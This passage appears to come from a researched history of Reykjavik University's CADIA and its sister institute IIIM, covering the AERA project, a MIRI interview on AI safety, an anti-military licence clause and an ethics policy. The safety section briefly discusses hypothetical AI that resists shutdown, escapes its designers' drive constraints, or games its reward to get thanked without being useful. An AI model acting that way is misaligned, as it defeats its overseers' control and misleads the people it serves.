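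He could answer, correctly, that people still choose a network's structure, data and training goals, though they do so less than before. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe language models that revise their own instructions and tools, produce feedback for further training and modify training pipelines. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a progression from people writing all the code before 2023 to AI agents that delegate work to other agents. The last stage would be agents that design and train their own successors.

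There is still little evidence that such systems get better at improving themselves. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point and with the same budget. The AERA experiments would not meet that standard either, since they measured how well S1 performed after watching, not whether it had become a faster learner. S1 also did not use AERA's tools for monitoring and controlling its own reasoning.

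Thórisson has not changed his position. Computer Weekly reported his view that the current approach will never lead to real machine intelligence and that a new paradigm will replace neural networks over the next three decades. In *The Future of AI Research*, Thórisson and Minsky (2022) argue that a generally intelligent system must represent causal relations, build up its knowledge step by step without outside help, and generate its own meaning, all within one architecture.

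In a 2024 paper, Thórisson and Talevi propose that a situation means something to a system when reliable causal models connect it to the system's goals, predictions and plans. Ice on the road means something to a driver because it changes how long the car will take to stop, and therefore what the driver should do. Under their theory, only an autonomous system can generate meaning. This partly excludes neural networks by definition, so the theory is hard to use as an argument against them.

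His strongest reply is the point about accumulating knowledge. In a 2019 paper, Thórisson and three co-authors described cumulative learning as continuously integrating new information with existing knowledge, without damaging existing skills. People do this all the time, but a large neural network does most of its learning in a separate training phase, and later training can erode what it learned before. Developers have partial workarounds, such as agents that save notes and skills between tasks, but the underlying network usually doesn't change.

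The claim about causes is harder to assess. Language models answer many questions about cause and effect although nobody gave them explicit causal models, so explicit models may not be necessary. To show that they are necessary, Thórisson's group would need a demanding task on which AERA succeeds and a neural network with similar resources fails. The interview did not provide that comparison. A current language model could handle the recycling questions without watching anyone for 20 hours, but only because it has trained on far more language than S1 encountered.

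### What Thórisson told MIRI about safety

Much of the MIRI interview was about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Thórisson opposed bans on lines of research, which he thought were unenforceable, and preferred to regulate how people apply the results. He compared the dangers of AI at that time to those of firearms, power tools and computer viruses. He had also written the CADIA Clause, an addition to software licences that forbids using the software to invade privacy, violate human rights, cause bodily or emotional harm, or wage or prepare for war. His group released AERA under a licence with this clause.

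Thórisson was less worried about superhuman AI than the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned that it might threaten humanity. Thórisson thought this fear came from picturing future AI as an extension of present software, which is brittle and fails unpredictably. He argued that a system like AERA would understand its own workings, and that people could "open the hood" and inspect its explicit logic. Its designers would also set its drives. The AERA report says that the system must not be able to rewrite the part that manages these drives, because it might then escape its designers' constraints. Thórisson expected the result to be more like "an autonomous hammer" than a power-hungry dictator. He added that the research was at an early stage and that AERA might never reach human-level intelligence.

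Muehlhauser replied that Hawking and others were probably worried about something else. MIRI's main concern was that a highly capable system might pursue the wrong goal, and might gather resources and resist being switched off because both would help with almost any goal. He asked whether Thórisson's points also answered that concern. Thórisson said "Yes, absolutely", and the interview ended there.

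His argument was incomplete. Being able to inspect a system would help people notice a bad goal, and fixed drives would stop the system from drifting away from a good one, but neither ensures that the designers choose the right goal. S1's designers, for example, wanted it to please the interviewer but gave it the goal of hearing "thank you" or another question. That did no harm in a conversation about recycling, but a much more capable agent with the same goal might find ways to get thanked without being useful.

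## How does CADIA fit into the university, and how has that changed?

CADIA has belonged to Reykjavik University's computer science department since it began, and its professors depend heavily on competitive grants. These go to individual researchers for particular projects, so a group's income can change a lot from year to year. In 2017, for example, Vilhjálmsson received two three-year grants of 45 million Icelandic krónur each, for Character Territoriality and the second phase of "Cities that Sustain Us". For 2016 and 2018, his CV lists only small grants for student projects. The biggest changes around CADIA have been in its leadership and its relationship with IIIM, the institute Thórisson set up next to it.

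### Who has run the centre

Thórisson and Björnsson directed CADIA together at first. Björnsson was still co-director in May 2012, when IIIM interviewed him for its newsletter. Vilhjálmsson was director from 2013 to 2016, according to his CV, so the joint leadership ended in 2012 or 2013. It is less clear whether the founders stepped down at the same time. Thórisson had been running IIIM since 2009, and the biographical note in its March 2013 newsletter describes him as a co-founder of CADIA but mentions no current post there. A later, undated IIIM page, *Advisory Board*, lists Björnsson as dean of computer science and former co-director of CADIA.

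Neither CADIA nor the university seems to have announced who took over in 2016, and it is unclear who leads the centre now. This matters less than it would in a company, because each professor raises money and supervises students separately. The research groups have continued, and Björnsson won his latest grant in March 2026.

### A new institute and the crash of 2008

Thórisson planned IIIM as a partner for CADIA. His proposal to Rannís, with Vilhjálmsson as co-applicant, suggested close ties between the two. IIIM was to be a non-profit institute. Companies would pay to take part and could then use all its results and software without royalties. By late 2008 several companies had agreed to join, and a seven-year state grant was in prospect. Thórisson calls it the second-largest research grant in Iceland's history up to then.

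Then Iceland's banks collapsed. In the essay that IIIM reprinted in 2013, Thórisson writes that the original partners withdrew one by one because they no longer knew whether they could pay what they had promised. The grant was still available, but only if the project found important partners. He thought the project would have no credibility without CCP, the Reykjavik company behind the online game *EVE Online*. Apart from the university, CCP was the only interested party that worked exclusively on software.

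Thórisson and his colleagues drafted new contracts that spelled out what a funding member would get and what the institute would do. He credits several people with helping, including Vilhjálmsson; John Vander Sande, the university's assistant rector; and Ari K. Jónsson, the dean of computer science, who later became rector. Jörg Siekmann, a founder of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), advised Thórisson. The university and CCP signed, and IIIM opened in late 2009.

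Thórisson wrote this account for a Danish government collection of success stories, so it may make the rescue sound neater than it was. The state grant is well documented. Iceland Review (2015) puts it at 400 million krónur, or about $3.1 million, and describes IIIM's field as one of three that received centre-of-excellence funding between 2009 and 2015. Vilhjálmsson's CV gives 55 million krónur and a term of seven years. If 55 million was the yearly amount, the total would be 385 million, close to Iceland Review's figure.

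### Research on one side, prototypes on the other

In his 2018 slides, Þórisson explains the division of labour with a ten-year timeline. Companies work at the near end, on products they can sell soon. University researchers work at the far end, where the opportunities are larger but nobody knows which ideas will succeed. IIIM was meant to work in the middle, turning discoveries into prototypes and then early demonstrations. It would also show academics which problems companies needed to solve. IIIM would have no more than one partner from any industry at a time, so that competitors wouldn't have to share with each other.

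Björnsson described the same problem from CADIA's side in the 2012 interview. He said academic research too often ends up in "dusty drawers" because the money runs out, the students leave, or the researchers have little interest in practical uses. As an example of how IIIM could help, he said CADIA had done some research with a leading game developer and then handed it to IIIM to develop further and bring to market. He hoped the project would become a showcase for the arrangement.

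Björnsson did not name the company or the project. CCP is an obvious candidate for the company. The project may have been the work on characters' social behaviour by Vilhjálmsson's group, which IIIM helped develop into the Impulsion Engine. That work had a three-year grant of about 40 million krónur, starting in 2008, for "humanoid agents in social game environments". If this was the project, the handover produced usable software, though it is hard to tell whether anyone made money from it.

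IIIM's work differed more clearly from CADIA's in its other projects. By 2015 it was working with about a dozen companies, according to Iceland Review. One project, with the Icelandic prosthetics maker Össur, used machine learning to help artificial limbs adapt to their wearers. Another produced software for the mobile devices of police officers on patrol.

The division was never strict. CADIA's professors also commercialised research without IIIM, as Björnsson did with his game-playing start-up. In 2009, Vilhjálmsson co-founded MindGames, which made games for training mental skills. IIIM also published basic research on AGI as well as prototypes.

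IIIM was also supposed to become financially independent. Thórisson's model was DFKI. He says it began in the same position as IIIM and had grown over 30 years to 900 researchers in five cities, while the public share of its funding fell from 100% to 7%. DFKI's success shows that this kind of institute can work in Germany, which has a far larger economy than Iceland and many more potential partner companies. IIIM outlived its seven-year grant and was still updating its policies in 2025, but it has remained much less prominent than DFKI.

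### Telling CADIA and IIIM apart

CADIA and IIIM are easy to confuse because they have shared people, a building and public events. IIIM's offices were on the second floor of the university's main building, at the same street address as CADIA. Thórisson was a professor at the university while he directed IIIM. Vilhjálmsson joined IIIM's board in 2015, while he was still CADIA's director, and Björnsson served as an adviser. Iceland Review described IIIM as independent but named CADIA and the School of Computer Science as its principal partners.

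The overlap also affects which body gets credit for research. Thórisson's 2018 slides list two Kurzweil awards among IIIM's achievements, but he and Nivel gave CADIA as their affiliation on the main AERA report. Among the organisers of the 2012 summer school on AGI, IIIM's newsletter listed Nivel under CADIA, and Deon Garrett and Pei Wang under IIIM. Anyone adding up the two bodies' papers and prizes could easily count some twice.

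The AI Festival was the most visible shared event. Thórisson had started it in CADIA's first years, and Vilhjálmsson produced the 2008 edition. It then lapsed until IIIM and CADIA revived it on 31 October 2014, as part of the university's celebrations of 50 years since the founding of its technical college. More than 100 people came for an afternoon of public talks and an exhibition by researchers and companies. IIIM called the festival "annual" in its newsletter despite the six-year gap, and there was another in 2016.

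The theme in 2014 was artificial general intelligence, and the talks covered both founders' interests. Thórisson argued that current software depends completely on its designers whenever its surroundings change. The games researcher Julian Togelius spoke about programs that can play many video games. According to IIIM's summary, a program that plays *Pac-Man* well could probably not play *Super Mario Bros.*, while a person who knows one such game quickly learns another.

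CADIA and IIIM also used the festival to launch the High-Tech Highway, a joint programme of advice for start-ups. Companies that wanted more could move on to IIIM's own accelerator, which offered about eight hours of free consulting over two months, or about 20 hours of help writing a joint grant application. At a separate open day held by CADIA and IIIM, IIIM's Jacky Mallett presented her simulation of a simple economy.

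### The CADIA Clause

Thórisson wrote the CADIA Clause, a licence term against military and other harmful uses, with Brent Britton, an American lawyer. It relies on a copyright owner's right to set the terms on which others may copy and use a program. A user who breaks those terms loses permission and may be infringing the copyright.

The clause applies only to people who use a program whose owner has chosen to include it, so it does not bind CADIA, despite its name. CADIA researchers can release software without it, and any programmer can adopt it, even one with no connection to Iceland. AERA is the clearest example of its use. There is little sign that it spread beyond Thórisson's circle, although programmers can add it without telling anyone.

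Other programmers have tried similar restrictions. Katz, in *Ethical open source licence dilemma*, cites the JSON licence, which requires people to use the software for "good, not evil". The CADIA Clause is more precise because it lists particular harms, but it still leaves difficult cases. For example, an army medical unit that used a program to schedule ambulances might be preparing for war or only treating the sick.

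Nobody seems to have published a detailed criticism of the CADIA Clause itself, probably because few people have used it. A well-known objection to licences of this kind is that they are not open source. The most widely used definition of open-source software, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use, so a program with the clause fails the definition even if its code is public. Many developers avoid such programs because they cannot safely combine them with other software. The clause would also be hard to enforce, because the software's owner would have to detect an army using it in secret and then take that army to court.

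### IIIM's refusal of military work

In 2015 IIIM published an ethics policy that applied nearly the same list of harms to its own work. The institute said the policy had taken several years to prepare. A project on the ethics of AI by Thorbjörn Kristjánsson, a master's student and IIIM intern, was probably part of that preparation, and it was shortlisted for a national student prize. IIIM printed the policy in a newsletter dated May (IIIM, 2015) and announced it to the press on 31 August.

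Under the policy, IIIM will not take part in projects meant to injure people, cause them severe distress, invade their privacy, violate their human rights, break the law or prepare for war. It also refuses all military funding, even for harmless research. It will not work with organisations that rely on military funding, or with a civilian institution if the military paid for 15% or more of its projects in the past five years.

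The last rule is less strict than press reports made it sound. A university with military funding for 10% of its projects would pass the test in the policy. This exception matters in practice because a complete ban would exclude many of the leading American universities. Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) nevertheless described a ban on working with any organisation that had received even partial military funding in the previous five years, as IIIM's own announcement had.

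The policy applies only to IIIM, so CADIA's professors can accept grants that IIIM would have to refuse, unless the university has its own rules. It also doesn't cover what IIIM's board members did elsewhere. Before he came to Reykjavik, Vilhjálmsson was technical director of a project that used a video game to teach American soldiers Arabic and the gestures that go with it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for it. IIIM could not accept that project now, even though a soldier who can talk to civilians may be less likely to harm them. Judging a project by who pays for it has this disadvantage, but a funding rule is much easier to apply than a prediction about how people will use the results.

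The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2015) called IIIM the first AI research and development group to reject military work. IIIM made the same claim but added "as far as we know". Universities had refused such work before, and in its introduction to the policy IIIM praises Japan's universities for having stayed away from military research for more than half a century. IIIM could plausibly claim only the first written policy of this kind at an AI laboratory.

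The policy was also easier to adopt in Iceland than it would have been elsewhere. Thórisson told Robohub that it suited a country with no standing army and almost no history of war. An American laboratory adopting it would have had to give up one of the field's main sources of money.

A few weeks after the announcement, Thórisson told Iceland Review that people who had already thought about the issue were overwhelmingly positive, but that the rest of the research community had hardly responded, which he found "a bit surprising". The policy does not seem to have been widely copied since. When IIIM updated it in April 2025, under the title *A Civilian A.I. Policy*, the institute suggested it might still be unique in the world. The new version has a revised introduction that mentions ChatGPT, but the rules are the same.

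### The 2022 review of the department

In November 2022 the Department of Computer Science invited three outside computer scientists to review its research: Geraldine Fitzpatrick of TU Wien, Kim Guldstrand Larsen of Aalborg University and Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. Wooldridge specialises in systems of several interacting agents, so he knew CADIA's field well. The review was "formative", meant to help the department improve rather than rank it or decide its funding.

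The panel's published praise is for CADIA's sister centre, ICE-TCS. The centre's *Annual Report 2022* quotes the panel as calling the theory group "a world-class center" and commending its publications, visitors and conferences. The panel also warned that the group had too few permanent staff to reach its full potential, advised it to agree on a shared research vision, and urged senior members to apply for European Research Council grants.

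Two of these comments raise questions about CADIA, though the comments cannot be taken as a judgement of it. CADIA is also small, so losing one professor could end a whole line of research. Its members would find it harder to agree on a shared vision, because they work on subjects as different as chess programs, virtual pedestrians and machines that write their own code.

Some of the department's recent leaders have also come from the theory group. Luca Aceto, who became chair in March 2019, and Henning Úlfarsson, who held the post by October 2025, both have ICE-TCS as their main research centre. Björnsson, from CADIA, has also served as dean, and there is no evidence that the change in leadership has hurt CADIA.

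### The master's programme and the national AI centre

Reykjavik University now offers a specialised master's degree in AI. The degree belongs to the university, but CADIA's professors teach relevant courses. In autumn 2024, for example, Vilhjálmsson taught one on virtual humans and another on natural language processing. Master's students are also important to the centre's research. Vilhjálmsson's CV lists nearly 30 completed master's theses he supervised, compared with two doctorates. One of the master's theses, in 2015, was by Stefán Ólafsson, who later joined the university's staff.

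In October 2025 an Icelandic group that includes Reykjavik University won funding from EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, for a national centre for AI and high-performance computing. The university put the project's value at 1.4 billion krónur. The European grant covers half of that, and the partners are to supply the other half through staff time, the use of their facilities and other resources. The centre is meant to give Icelandic companies and public bodies free access to computing power and expert advice. Much of the computing power will come through a link to LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland.

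Almannarómur, a non-profit organisation for Icelandic language technology, leads the project. The other members are Reykjavik University, the Árni Magnússon Institute for Icelandic Studies, the national weather service, and the University of Iceland with its science park, where the centre has its offices. Reykjavik University's main contribution is in training and skills, along with its facilities for virtual reality, robotics and sleep research. CADIA is not itself a partner, though its professors may well do some of this work as university staff. The new centre is a separate body that helps other organisations to use AI, whereas CADIA does research on it.
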